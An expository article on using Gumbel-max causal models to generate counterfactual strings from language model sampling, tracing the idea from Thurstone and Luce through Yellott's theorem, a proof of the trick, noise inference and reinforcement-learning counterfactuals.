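# Gumbel-max causal models of language model sampling and the string counterfactuals they generate

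## Why rerunning a changed model does not give a counterfactual

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. To write, it draws one piece at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A *string counterfactual* is the text that a particular run would have produced if something had been different, such as a word in the prompt or the model's weights, and the random draws had gone the same way. The idea comes from the theory of causation, where a counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different.

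In 2024, two groups independently generated counterfactuals from language models using the Gumbel-max trick, a way of sampling that separates the randomness from the model's computation. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues changed words in the text (*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, 2024), while Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues changed the models themselves (*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, 2024).

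Rerunning a changed model produces a valid sample from that model, but it doesn't show what the original string would have been if the model had been changed. Finding that out requires a causal model of the sampling process.

### How a language model produces text

The pieces are called tokens: words, parts of words, punctuation marks, and a special token that ends the text. Write $w_{<t}$ for the context, meaning all the tokens before position $t$. A neural network with weights $\theta$ maps the context to a vector $h_\theta(w_{<t})$, and a matrix $E$ and a vector $b$ turn that into one score per token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits:

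$$\ell(w; w_{<t}) = (E\,h_\theta(w_{<t}) + b)_w$$

The softmax function converts them into probabilities:

$$p(w \mid w_{<t}) = \frac{\exp \ell(w; w_{<t})}{\sum_{w'} \exp \ell(w'; w_{<t})}$$

A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable. A sampler draws one token according to these probabilities, the program appends it to the context, and the network computes new logits for the longer text. This repeats until the sampler draws the end token.

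The model computes the probabilities deterministically, and chance enters only when a token is drawn from them. A setting called the temperature controls the amount of randomness. A high temperature evens out the probabilities, while one near zero puts almost all the weight on the top token. Developers could remove the randomness entirely, but Chatzi and colleagues point to evidence that models perform worse without it.

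A single draw can greatly affect the text that follows, because the drawn token becomes part of every later context. But an ordinary language model keeps only the token, with no record of how it was drawn.

### Structural causal models

A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of equations that separates what a system computes from what chance feeds into it. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, build one from exogenous variables $U$, which factors outside the model determine, and endogenous variables $V$, which the model itself determines. Each endogenous variable has an equation

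$$v_i = f_i(pa_i, u_i)$$

that computes its value from its direct causes $pa_i$ (its "parents") and its own share of the exogenous noise. A probability distribution over $U$ completes the model. All the randomness sits in $U$, so once the noise has a definite value, everything else follows.

A simple example is a game in which someone rolls two dice out of sight and reports only the sum, $X = U_1 + U_2$, and the difference, $Y = U_1 - U_2$. The dice are the exogenous noise. An intervention replaces one of the equations and leaves the other equations and the dice unchanged. If the reporter decides to announce a sum of 2 whatever the dice show, the equation for $X$ becomes $X = 2$, which causal theorists write as $do(X=2)$. A player who hears an honest "2" knows that both dice show 1, so the difference is 0. Under the dishonest rule, the difference is 0 with probability 1/6, the same as if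 nobody had announced anything.

Text generation fits the same mould. Chatzi and colleagues write the token at position $i$ as

$$T_i = f_T(D_i, U_i)$$

where $D_i$ is the network's probability distribution at that position, $U_i$ is the noise, and $f_T$ is the sampler. The noise at each position is independent of the noise at every other. Ravfogel and colleagues also count the model's weights among the endogenous variables, so an edit to the weights is an intervention just as much as overwriting a token is. They need a slightly more general definition too. The textbook SCM has finitely many variables, whereas a string can be of any length, so they allow an infinite sequence of variables as long as every chain of causes has a beginning.

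### Seeing, doing and imagining

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of this theory, sorts causal questions into three levels called association, intervention and counterfactual. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) matches them to seeing, doing and imagining. Suppose a model answers a question about its favourite colour by naming a colour and then something of that colour.

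We can measure association by counting alone. Among a few thousand responses, most of those that end in "sea" presumably name blue, so seeing "sea" at the end raises the probability that the colour was blue.

An intervention overwrites a word in the response. If the program forces the last word to be "sea", the share of responses naming blue doesn't change, because the colour comes earlier in the text. If it forces the colour to be "purple", the endings shift, perhaps towards lavender. With enough runs of the altered process, we can estimate the probability of any ending as accurately as we like.

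A *counterfactual* question is about one response that already exists. Here, the response named blue and ended with the sea, and the question is how that same response would have ended had the colour been purple. Pearl writes such quantities as $P(y_x \mid x', y')$, the probability that the outcome would have been $y$ under $x$, given that $x'$ and $y'$ actually happened. In this example, $x$ is "purple", $x'$ is "blue" and $y'$ is the ending about the sea.

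Observational, interventional and counterfactual questions can have very different answers, as a made-up medical population from Bareinboim and colleagues shows. In it, 74% of the patients who take a certain drug survive, against 32% of those who don't. But survival would be 25% if everyone took the drug and 40% if no one did, so the drug does harm on average. Treated patients survive more often because doctors prescribe the drug mainly to people with a symptom that only the naturally resistant develop. The counterfactual figure is different again, since about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have lived with the drug.

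The researchers calculated that last figure from equations they wrote themselves. No trial could have produced it, because nobody can revive the dead patients and treat them. More generally, Bareinboim and colleagues prove that data from one level are almost never enough to answer questions at a higher one.

### Infer, change, rerun

The standard way to compute a counterfactual from a full SCM has three steps. Abduction uses what happened to update the noise distribution from $P(U)$ to $P(U \mid \text{evidence})$. Action replaces the equation that the intervention targets. Prediction then runs the changed model on noise drawn from the updated distribution.

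The dice game is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose the reporter announced a sum of 4, and a player wonders what the other number would have been if the rules had called for the product of the dice instead of their difference.

- Infer: the dice showed (1, 3), (2, 2) or (3, 1), each with probability 1/3.
- Change: replace $Y = U_1 - U_2$ with $Y = U_1 \times U_2$.
- Rerun: the product would have been 3 with probability 2/3 and 4 with probability 1/3.

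If the player had also heard the original difference, 2, only the roll (3, 1) would remain possible, and the product would certainly have been 3. Rolling the dice again under the new rule can give a product as high as 36, and gives 3 only one time in eighteen.

The example also shows that inference can make independent noise variables dependent. The two dice were rolled independently, but once we know that they add up to 4, we can work out either one from the other. In Ravfogel and colleagues' definition of a counterfactual distribution, the noise follows its posterior and need not stay independent.

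Computing a counterfactual takes three steps: infer the noise from the observed string, change the model, and compute the new string with the inferred noise. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) explains that skipping a step answers a lower-level question. Skipping the change gives an association, and skipping the inference gives the effect of an intervention. Rerunning a changed language model skips the inference, because the new run draws new noise and doesn't use the old string.

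### The favourite colour example

Chatzi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hypothetical exchange. A user asks a model for its favourite colour, and it answers, "My favorite color is blue. It is the color of the sea." The counterfactual question is what the rest of the answer would have been if the model had said "purple" instead of "blue".

The obvious approach is to feed the model the question and the beginning of the response, with "blue" changed to "purple", and let it continue. In the illustration, the original response included a remark about the sea, but the new one thanks the user for asking and asks for the user's own favourite. The change to "purple" need not have caused this difference. In a control that keeps "blue", the model also thanks the user for asking and doesn't mention the sea, although only the random draws have changed.

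Resampling does not give counterfactuals because it can change the string even when the intervention is empty. An empty intervention should return the original string, since nothing has been changed. After a real intervention, the resampled string therefore reflects both the intervention's effect and new random noise. With the original noise held fixed, the illustrated response continues "It is the color of lavender." This keeps the original sentence structure and changes the part that depends on the colour.

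Reusing the random seed gives the rerun the same sequence of random numbers, but they are used for different words because the inputs have different lengths, as Chatzi and colleagues point out in a footnote. If each word is one token, the original run used the first five sets of random numbers to draw "My favorite color is blue" and the sixth to draw the next word. In the rerun, "My favorite color is purple" is already part of the input, so the model draws the word after "purple" with the first set, which originally produced "My". Every later draw is also shifted by five places.

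When the intervention changes the weights but not the prompt, the inputs do match, and reusing the seed keeps the random draws aligned. But this requires the original seed, which is rarely available for strings found outside controlled experiments. The outcome also depends on how the sampler turns random numbers into tokens, so two samplers that implement the same probabilities can produce different counterfactual strings once the intervention changes those probabilities.

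### Does the old draw matter at all?

Not everyone accepts that rerunning falls short. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, defends what he calls the simple semantics: to learn what a model might have produced from a different prompt, run it on that prompt. In symbols, with stars marking the counterfactual prompt and output,

$$P^*(y^* \mid y, x, x^*) = P(y^* \mid x^*)$$

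and the actual output $y$ drops out. Everyone agrees on this at temperature zero, where the output is simply a function of the prompt. Beckers extends it to sampling by treating each draw as irreducibly random, with no hidden noise behind it. What happened then shows only how the actual input turned out. Since every token depends on the whole prompt, changing the prompt changes the input to every draw, and the old outcomes have no bearing on the new ones. (An unchanged prompt still returns the actual output, so the view passes the empty-intervention test by definition.)

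He also has a good argument against relying too heavily on the machine's own random numbers. If a sampler took its seed from the clock, the most likely output under another prompt would depend on whether the question added "and if it had been Wednesday instead of Tuesday", which is an absurd account of what anyone means by the question.

The disagreement is sharpest in his example with 1,000 equally likely outcomes and a switch that has no effect on their probabilities. With the switch off, outcome 1 came up. Under the simple semantics, if the switch had been on, all 1,000 outcomes would have been equally likely, so the result would almost certainly have been different. If the outcome is a function of its probabilities and some fixed noise, as in the equation for $T_i$ above, it would still have been 1.

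For a truly chancy event, either verdict is defensible. But the simple semantics is awkward for text, because after a change to one irrelevant word of the prompt, the original string is no longer evidence of what the model would have produced. Beckers also limits the argument to changes of prompt and leaves changes to a model's parameters for future work. The case against rerunning therefore depends on choosing to treat the random draw as a fact about the run that the intervention would not have changed.

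### Pairs that differ only by the intervention

Interpretability researchers, who study how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour, steer models by shifting their hidden states, or edit the weights to alter a single fact, and they want to know whether anything else changed. The ideal evidence is what Ravfogel and colleagues call a minimal pair. If an intervention is supposed to change the grammatical number of a noun, the strings before and after should differ only in that. Two independent samples can't show this, since they would differ even if the intervention did nothing.

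Many analyses avoid sampling noise by using greedy decoding, which takes the token with the highest logit at every step. This allows a fair comparison of a model's output before and after a change, and if the model always decodes greedily, the changed output is a counterfactual. But Ravfogel and colleagues point out that greedy decoding can't provide the counterfactual of a particular observed string. A sampled sentence usually contains several tokens that were not the top choice, and the changed model's greedy output does not depend on the random draws that produced them.

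## From choice theory to the Gumbel-max trick, 1927 to 2014

Treating sampling as an equation $T_i = f_T(D_i, U_i)$ requires choosing the function $f_T$ and the noise $U_i$. Both groups that generated string counterfactuals in 2024 add separate noise to each token's logit and take the token with the largest sum. The idea comes from psychologists who, long before language models, wanted to explain why people's choices are inconsistent.

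### Thurstone's noisy comparisons

Someone who compares the same two handwriting samples on different days won't always prefer the same one. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, explained this by supposing that each look at a sample produces an impression on a mental scale, and that this impression fluctuates from one occasion to the next. The observer prefers whichever sample makes the stronger impression. The closer two samples lie on the scale, the more often the fluctuations reverse their order, so the proportion of judgments that go each way measures the distance between them.

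In modern notation, option $i$ has a fixed value $u_i$ and a random deviation $X_i$, and the chooser takes the option with the largest $u_i + X_i$. Thurstone gave the deviations a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. In the simplest of his five cases they are independent and all have the same spread, which serves as the unit of the scale. The probability of preferring option 1 to option 2 is then

$$P(1 \text{ over } 2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{u_1 - u_2}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

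where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An observer prefers a sample that lies one unit above another about 76% of the time.

Thurstone defined the scale as the spacing of the samples that makes the deviations normal, rather than presenting the normal curve as a discovery about the mind. He reported that this fitted the data very closely and suggested that triangular or other distributions might be worth trying. He also worried that the deviations might be correlated, since an observer in a generous mood might overrate both samples at once.

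### Luce's axiom and the softmax

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce took a different approach in his 1959 book *Individual Choice Behavior*. He put a condition directly on the choice probabilities, with no hidden process behind them. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection*, write the condition, known as the choice axiom, as

$$P(a, M) = P(a, M') \sum_{a' \in M'} P(a', M)$$

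where $P(a, M)$ is the probability of choosing $a$ from the set $M$, and $M'$ is any smaller set that also contains $a$. The chance of choosing $a$ from the full set is the chance of choosing something in $M'$, times the chance of choosing $a$ when $M'$ is all there is.

Suppose a language model names blue as its favourite colour with probability 50%, green with 30% and purple with 20%. If purple is removed, the axiom requires the odds of blue against green to stay at 5 to 3, so blue rises to 62.5% and green to 37.5%.

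It takes one step to get from here to the softmax. Let $M$ be the set of all the options and write $v(a)$ for $P(a, M)$. Rearranging the axiom gives

$$P(a, M') = \frac{v(a)}{\sum_{a' \in M'} v(a')}$$

for every smaller set $M'$. Each option therefore has a single positive number attached to it, and only the ratios between these numbers affect the probabilities. With $u(a) = \log v(a)$, the formula becomes the softmax function, and $u(a)$ is the logit. Economists use the same formula under the name "multinomial logit".

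A language model with a softmax output satisfies the axiom by construction. Top-$k$ sampling, for example, keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, which leaves the odds between any two of them unchanged.

The axiom is an empirical prediction about people, and testing it fully requires choices from every possible set of options. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm give the example of an experiment that offers only $\{a,b,c\}$, $\{a,d\}$, $\{b,d\}$ and $\{c,d\}$. This experiment can't test the axiom directly, because none of the pairs is a subset of the trio. The results could still contradict Luce's formula, which implies that if people choose $a$ over $d$ more often than they choose $b$ over $d$, they won't choose $a$ less often than $b$ from the trio.

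### When the two theories agree

For choices between two options, Thurstone's and Luce's theories are almost impossible to tell apart. Luce's formula gives

$$P(1 \text{ over } 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_1 - u_2)}}$$

which is the logistic curve. After adjusting the scale so that the underlying noise has the same spread as Thurstone's, options one unit apart give 78% instead of 76%, and options two units apart give 93% instead of 92%.

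Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, describes how psychologists tried to close the remaining gap by replacing the normal noise. In 1957 Adams and Messick showed that a model of Thurstone's kind reproduces Luce's probabilities for pairs exactly when the difference between two noise terms has a logistic distribution. Holman and Marley later found a noise distribution that reproduces Luce's probabilities for sets of any size. Yellott calls it the double exponential, and machine learning researchers call it the Gumbel distribution, after the statistician Emil Gumbel. Nobody had yet settled whether any other distribution would also work.

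Yellott proved that others work for pairs, but that only the Gumbel works once there are three or more options. His theorem makes these assumptions:

- Each option has a fixed value $u_i$, which is the same in every set that contains it, and the chooser takes the option with the largest $u_i + X_i$.
- The deviations $X_i$ are independent and share one distribution $F$. The difference between two of them has a continuous distribution function that rises strictly over the whole number line, so no choice probability is ever 0 or 1.
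- The comparison covers a "complete choice experiment", meaning the choice probabilities for every subset of two or more options. With three options, these are the three pairs and the trio.
- The model and Luce's axiom allow exactly the same collections of probabilities when the values $u_i$ range over all real numbers.

Under these conditions, the noise must have the distribution function

$$F(x) = \exp\!\left(-e^{-(ax+b)}\right), \qquad a > 0$$

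The constant $b$ shifts all the sums equally, so it doesn't affect the choice. The constant $a$ sets the spread of the noise relative to the values, which corresponds to dividing by the temperature in a language model.

Choices between pairs cannot determine the noise distribution because they depend on the noise only through the difference $X_1 - X_2$. Yellott's proof uses the characteristic function $c(t)$, the average of $e^{itX}$, which determines a distribution completely. The characteristic function of the difference is $c(t)\,c(-t) = |c(t)|^2$, which fixes the size of the complex number $c(t)$ but not its angle, so two different noise distributions can agree on every pair. Yellott took an example from a 1964 paper by R. G. Laha, in which the formula for the alternative distribution's characteristic function fills at least a page.

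Choices among three options also depend on how $X_2 - X_1$ and $X_3 - X_1$ vary together, and the joint characteristic function of these is $c(s)\,c(t)\,c(-s-t)$. If two noise distributions agree on this expression, the ratio $h$ of their characteristic functions satisfies

$$h(s)\,h(t) = h(s+t)$$

The only admissible solutions are $h(t) = e^{ibt}$, so the two distributions differ by a constant shift. The ratio is defined for every $t$ because the Gumbel distribution's characteristic function is never zero. Yellott conjectured that three options would identify every other noise distribution as well, but later published a counterexample, which doesn't affect the result for the Gumbel.

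The theorem depends heavily on having probabilities for many different choices, because a single table of probabilities reveals very little about the noise. If three options are equally likely, any continuous noise fits, as long as it is independent and has the same distribution for each option. The theorem also requires independence. Yellott notes that adding one random amount to all the options, as Thurstone's generous mood would, changes none of the choices, so it could not be detected from choice data. Finally, the theorem assumes that the chooser adds noise to each option and picks the largest sum. Ravfogel and colleagues cite it in support of using Gumbel noise for language models, but it doesn't rule out samplers that work in some other way.

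Yellott also offers a more intuitive reason to single out the Gumbel. Someone who can choose coffee, tea or milk should presumably be just as likely to end up with coffee when the tray holds ten identical cups of each. He proved that within Thurstone's framework this holds only for Gumbel noise. The best of ten cups has a noise term equal to the largest of ten deviations, and for the Gumbel with $a = 1$ and $b = 0$,

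$$F(x)^{10} = \exp\!\left(-10\,e^{-x}\right) = F(x - \log 10)$$

The largest of ten Gumbel variables is thus another Gumbel variable, shifted up by $\log 10$. Every drink shifts by the same amount, so the probabilities don't change. With normal noise, the largest of ten deviations varies less than a single one, which favours the more popular drink. If coffee lies one unit above tea, the chance of choosing coffee over tea rises from 76% with one cup of each to about 89% with ten.

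### Proof of the Gumbel-max trick

A standard Gumbel variable $U$ has the distribution function $P(U \le x) = \exp(-e^{-x})$. Its mean is about 0.58 (Euler's constant, $\gamma$) and its variance is $\pi^2/6$. About 90% of draws fall between −1.1 and 3.0, with a longer tail on the high side. To generate one, a program can draw a uniform random number $R$ between 0 and 1 and compute $-\log(-\log R)$. Adding a constant $\alpha$ gives a variable with distribution Gumbel($\alpha$), whose distribution function and density are

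$$F_\alpha(x) = \exp\!\left(-e^{\alpha - x}\right), \qquad f_\alpha(x) = e^{\alpha - x}\exp\!\left(-e^{\alpha - x}\right)$$

Suppose there are $V$ tokens with logits $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_V$. The Gumbel-max trick draws independent standard Gumbel noise $U_i$ for each token, computes the noisy logits $Y_i = \ell_i + U_i$, and chooses the token with the largest noisy logit. Token $k$ is chosen with exactly its softmax probability, $e^{\ell_k}/Z$, where $Z = \sum_i e^{\ell_i}$.

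First, suppose that the noisy logit of token $k$ equals $y$. Token $k$ has the largest noisy logit if all the others are below $y$. They are independent, so their probabilities multiply:

$$\prod_{i \ne k} F_{\ell_i}(y) = \exp\!\Big(-e^{-y}\sum_{i \ne k} e^{\ell_i}\Big)$$

Next, multiply by the density of $Y_k$ at $y$. This density contains the factor $\exp(-e^{\ell_k - y})$, which is just the term missing from the sum. The result is the density for token $k$ coming out on top with a noisy logit of $y$:

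$$e^{\ell_k - y}\exp\!\left(-Z e^{-y}\right)$$

Finally, add up over all possible values of $y$. Substituting $s = e^{-y}$ gives

$$P(k \text{ is largest}) = e^{\ell_k}\int_0^\infty e^{-Zs}\,ds = \frac{e^{\ell_k}}{Z}$$

which completes the proof.

In the colour example, the weights 5, 3 and 2 give the right probabilities, so the logits can be $\log 5 \approx 1.61$, $\log 3 \approx 1.10$ and $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. If the noise is −0.3 for blue, 0.9 for green and 0.1 for purple, the noisy logits are 1.31, 2.00 and 0.79, so the model outputs green. Over many draws, it would output green 30% of the time.

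The trick can sample from any discrete probability distribution, not just the softmax output of a neural network. As Oberst and Sontag (2019) point out in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, the logarithms of the probabilities can serve as logits.

The direction of the comparison matters because the Gumbel distribution is asymmetric. Taking the smallest noisy logit would not give softmax probabilities for the least preferred option. Luce had already proved that no noise distribution in Thurstone's framework can satisfy his axiom for both best and worst choices, except when all the options are equally likely. This follows from Yellott's theorem, because picking the smallest sum is the same as flipping all the signs and picking the largest, and a flipped Gumbel is not a Gumbel. Reversing the signs of the logits but not the noise, then picking the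 largest sum, avoids the problem.

### The same draw as a race

Exponentiating turns the trick into a race. Define a waiting time $E_i = e^{-Y_i}$ for each token, so that the largest noisy logit corresponds to the shortest wait. The distribution function of $Y_i$ gives

$$P(E_i > t) = P(Y_i < -\log t) = \exp\!\left(-e^{\ell_i}\,t\right)$$

This is an exponential distribution, the usual model for the time until an event that is equally likely at any moment. Yellott's version of Holman and Marley's proof also uses it.

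We can pick a colour by giving each one an alarm clock and taking the colour whose clock rings first. Each clock rings at a constant average rate: 5 times a minute for blue, 3 for green and 2 for purple. Together the clocks ring 10 times a minute on average, so the first ring comes after six seconds on average, and blue rings first half the time. In general the first ring has rate $Z$, and it comes from token $k$ with probability $e^{\ell_k}/Z$.

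Because the rates never change, a first ring after two seconds is just as likely to be blue as a first ring after twenty. The time of the first ring is therefore independent of which clock rings. The time already passed also doesn't affect how much longer the other clocks will take to ring. If green rings first, after six seconds, blue's remaining wait still averages twelve seconds, as it did at the start.

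### The noise behind a known choice

Finding a counterfactual for an existing string requires inferring the noise that could have produced each chosen token. *A\* Sampling* (Maddison, Tarlow and Minka, 2014) sets out the probability results needed for this, most of which were already well known.

The density for token $k$ coming out on top with a noisy logit of $m$, found in the proof of the trick, splits into two factors:

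$$e^{\ell_k - m}\exp\!\left(-Z e^{-m}\right) = \frac{e^{\ell_k}}{Z} \times Z e^{-m}\exp\!\left(-Z e^{-m}\right)$$

The first factor is the softmax probability of $k$, and the second is the density of a Gumbel($\log Z$) variable. Since the first doesn't depend on $m$ and the second doesn't depend on $k$, the largest noisy logit has a Gumbel($\log Z$) distribution and is independent of which token attains it.

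For the other tokens, start from the density of all the noisy logits together when $k$ has the largest, $m$, and every other $y_i$ lies below it. Multiplying and dividing by $F_{\ell_i}(m)$ for each of the other tokens gives

$$f_{\ell_k}(m)\prod_{i\ne k} f_{\ell_i}(y_i) = \underbrace{f_{\ell_k}(m)\prod_{i \ne k}F_{\ell_i}(m)}_{(e^{\ell_k}/Z)\,f_{\log Z}(m)} \times \prod_{i \ne k}\frac{f_{\ell_i}(y_i)}{F_{\ell_i}(m)}$$

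Each fraction on the right is the density of a Gumbel($\ell_i$) variable truncated at $m$, so values above $m$ are impossible and the remaining density is scaled up to integrate to 1. Dividing by the softmax probability of $k$ gives the distribution of the noisy logits given that $k$ was chosen. To sample from it, one draws the maximum $m$ from Gumbel($\log Z$) and assigns it to the observed token, then draws every other noisy logit independently from its own Gumbel distribution, truncated at $m$. Subtracting the logits recovers the noise. In the race, this means drawing the time of the first ring and adding a fresh wait to it for every other clock.

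The maximum has the same distribution whether the chosen token was likely or unlikely, but an unlikely token starts from a lower logit, so it needs more noise to reach the same value. If the chosen token's probability was $p$, its noise has the distribution Gumbel($-\log p$), with mean $\gamma - \log p$. This mean is about 1.3 for a token with probability one half and about 7.5, far outside the usual range, for a token with probability one in a thousand. An unlikely token in a string is therefore strong evidence of an unusually large noise draw for that token, and that draw stays the same when someone changes the model.

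Maddison and colleagues used these results to draw exact samples from continuous distributions, which have infinitely many options. Their "top-down" method begins with the overall maximum and splits the remaining options into two groups. The highest noisy value in each group is again a Gumbel variable, located at the logarithm of the group's total weight and truncated at the value above it in the tree. The method then splits each group in the same way. The choice of splits does not affect the final distribution. *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity* (2021) gives a version of the algorithm for finite sets. A language model's vocabulary is finite and its logits are known, so each remaining token can be its own group, without a tree.

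The obvious alternative, rejection sampling, redraws the noise for the whole vocabulary until the observed token is selected. This gives the right distribution, but it takes $1/p$ attempts on average for a token with probability $p$. For a token with probability one in a thousand and a vocabulary of 100,000, that means about 100 million noise values, compared with 100,000 for the direct method.

The average cost over the model's own output is even worse. The model produces token $k$ with probability $p_k$, and reproducing it takes $1/p_k$ attempts on average, so the expected number of attempts is

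$$\sum_{k=1}^{V} p_k \times \frac{1}{p_k} = V$$

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, rejection sampling would need an average of 10 billion noise values for each position in the string, most of them spent trying to match rare tokens. Matching a whole string at once would be impractical, since a string of 25 tokens with probability 10% each would take an average of $10^{25}$ attempts.

One could also fix the maximum first and redraw the other noisy logits until they fall below it. Maddison and colleagues mention this option but prefer to invert the truncated distribution function, which produces a valid draw from a single uniform random number, however low the maximum is.

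## Counterfactual trajectories in Markov decision processes, 2018 to 2019

The causal use of Gumbel noise came from reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error. Researchers wanted to know how a recorded episode would have gone if the agent had acted differently.

In a Markov decision process (MDP), an agent in state $s_t$ takes an action $a_t$, receives a reward and moves to a new state drawn from a distribution $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. This distribution depends only on the current state and action. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent gets only incomplete or noisy observations of the state. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy.

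### Inferring the level in Sokoban

Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, turned POMDPs into structural causal models by writing each random step as a deterministic function with its own independent noise:

$$S_{t+1} = f(S_t, A_t, U_t)$$

The agent's actions also have an equation, so replacing one policy with another is an intervention on that equation. Suitable functions for these equations always exist. They can be built, for example, by inverse transform sampling, which divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible outcomes and selects the outcome whose part contains a uniform random number.

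The team wanted to train and evaluate policies with less real experience. A learned simulator can supply extra episodes, but a policy trained on unrealistic episodes may fail in the real environment. They instead took a real recorded episode, inferred the noise behind it, and ran a different policy on the same noise.

On average, this gives the same results as fresh simulation, provided the model is correct. If $\hat{x}$ is the recorded data and $I$ the intervention, then

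$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat{x} \sim p}\!\left[p^{do(I) \mid \hat{x}}(x)\right] = p^{do(I)}(x)$$

The left side averages the counterfactual distributions over all the data that might have been recorded. An intervention does not change the noise, and averaging the posteriors over all possible data gives the prior, so the average counterfactual distribution is the ordinary interventional distribution. In the dice game, if a player infers a distribution over the dice from each announced sum, the average of these distributions over many rounds approaches the distribution of two fair dice.

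Inferring the noise gains nothing on average if the model is perfect, but it helps when the rules of the environment are easy to model and the noise distribution is not. Buesing and colleagues tested this on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them. Their version had a 10 × 10 grid, three boxes and 50 moves, and each observation hid most of the grid at random. The moves were deterministic, so the noise that mattered was the starting level.

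They supplied the true rules and trained neural networks to generate levels. Without data from an episode, the network often produced unsolvable levels, and the resulting estimates of a policy's performance were far off. The error shrank as the network received more of the episode, and with all 50 steps the network recovered the level reliably. Importance sampling, the standard method, reweights recorded episodes by how much more likely the new policy makes them. Its relative error was above 0.8 because the recorded player had moved at random. Policies trained on the inferred levels outperformed policies trained on levels generated from scratch.

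During training, the networks saw the true levels, which are rarely available in practice. Buesing and colleagues think their most restrictive assumption is probably that the noise can be inferred accurately. If the inference is wrong, bad luck can be mistaken for bad play, which makes the alternatives look too good.

Sokoban also avoids a problem that affects text generation, which is deciding which function $f$ should turn noise into a random choice. Once the level and the moves are known, only one outcome is possible, so the form of $f$ doesn't matter. When transitions are random, many functions give the same probabilities, and the averaging result gives no basis for choosing among them because it holds for all of them.

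### One set of probabilities, two counterfactuals

Oberst and Sontag were interested in individual episodes. One may ask, for example, whether a patient who died in hospital would have lived under different treatment. Courts ask this in malpractice cases, where the claimant has to show that the injury would not have happened "but for" the substandard care.

They showed that knowing all of an MDP's probabilities isn't enough to answer such questions. Suppose a patient can end up in one of four states, and changing the action from $a$ to $a'$ changes the probabilities as follows.

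| Outcome | Probability under $a$ | Probability under $a'$ | Factor of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 2.5 |

The doctor took action $a$ and outcome 2 occurred. We can find the counterfactual under $a'$ by assuming that inverse transform sampling with a single uniform number $U$ generates the outcomes.

If the outcomes lie along the interval in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, outcome 2 occupies the range from 0.25 to 0.5 under $a$, so $U$ must be in that range. Under $a'$, outcome 1 disappears, outcome 2 moves to the range from 0 to 0.25, and outcome 3 moves to the range from 0.25 to 0.5, so the counterfactual outcome is certainly 3.

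If the outcomes are instead ordered 1, 2, 4, 3, the observation again places $U$ between 0.25 and 0.5. But under $a'$ outcome 4 covers the interval from 0.25 to 0.75, so the counterfactual outcome is certainly 4.

Data cannot show which order is right, because both samplers give the same probabilities under $a$ and under $a'$. A trial of either action would produce the same frequencies under both samplers, however many patients took part. To distinguish the samplers, someone would have to try both actions on the same patient with the same $U$.

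With the order 1, 2, 3, 4, switching to $a'$ changes the outcome from 2 to 3, which looks strange because the switch makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves the probability of outcome 2 unchanged. Oberst and Sontag looked for a condition that would rule out such changes.

### Monotonicity, the condition for two outcomes

Epidemiologists already had a condition of this kind for questions with two possible treatments and two possible outcomes. In *Probabilities of Causation* (2013, first published in 2000), Tian and Pearl studied the *probability of necessity*, which is the chance that an outcome would not have occurred without the treatment, given that both occurred.

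Suppose that a randomised trial finds 60% survival with a drug and 40% without it. These results are consistent with the drug having saved anywhere from one third to all of the treated survivors. At one extreme, the drug harms nobody, so 40 of every 60 treated survivors would have lived without it and the drug saved the other 20. At the other extreme, the drug saves the 60% of people who would have died without it and kills the 40% who would have lived.

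*Monotonicity* rules out the second story by assuming that the treatment never turns a good outcome into a bad one. With $x$ for treatment, $x'$ for no treatment and $y$ for survival, the probability of necessity in a randomised trial is then

$$\frac{P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid x')}{P(y \mid x)}$$

which here is exactly one third.

Monotonicity is a substantial assumption about individuals. The invented drug population discussed earlier violates it, because that drug does harm on average but would have saved a few patients. Tian and Pearl show that combining experimental and observational data can sometimes refute monotonicity, but passing their test doesn't prove it. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) weakens the assumption for outcomes that remain random even when every hidden factor is fixed. It requires only that treatment never lower the probability of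 the good outcome, and the formula above then gives a lower bound instead of an exact value.

### Counterfactual stability

For more than two outcomes, Oberst and Sontag proposed a condition called *counterfactual stability*. Let $p_i$ be the probability of outcome $i$ before the intervention and $p_i'$ its probability afterwards. A model satisfies the condition if, whenever outcome $i$ occurred, every other outcome $j$ obeys

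$$\frac{p_i'}{p_i} \ge \frac{p_j'}{p_j} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad P(\text{counterfactual outcome is } j \mid i \text{ occurred}) = 0$$

The outcome can change from $i$ to $j$ only if the intervention multiplies the probability of $j$ by a larger factor than that of $i$. This can happen even when both probabilities fall, for example if that of $i$ falls by half and that of $j$ by a tenth. If no other outcome has a larger factor than $i$, the outcome stays the same, so an intervention that doesn't affect the probabilities doesn't change the outcome.

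With only two outcomes, stability implies monotonicity. If the drug raises the probability of survival, it lowers the probability of death, so the probability of survival is multiplied by the larger factor. A patient who survived without the drug would therefore also have survived with it. A patient who died despite the drug would also have died without it, because removing the drug raises the probability of death and lowers that of survival.

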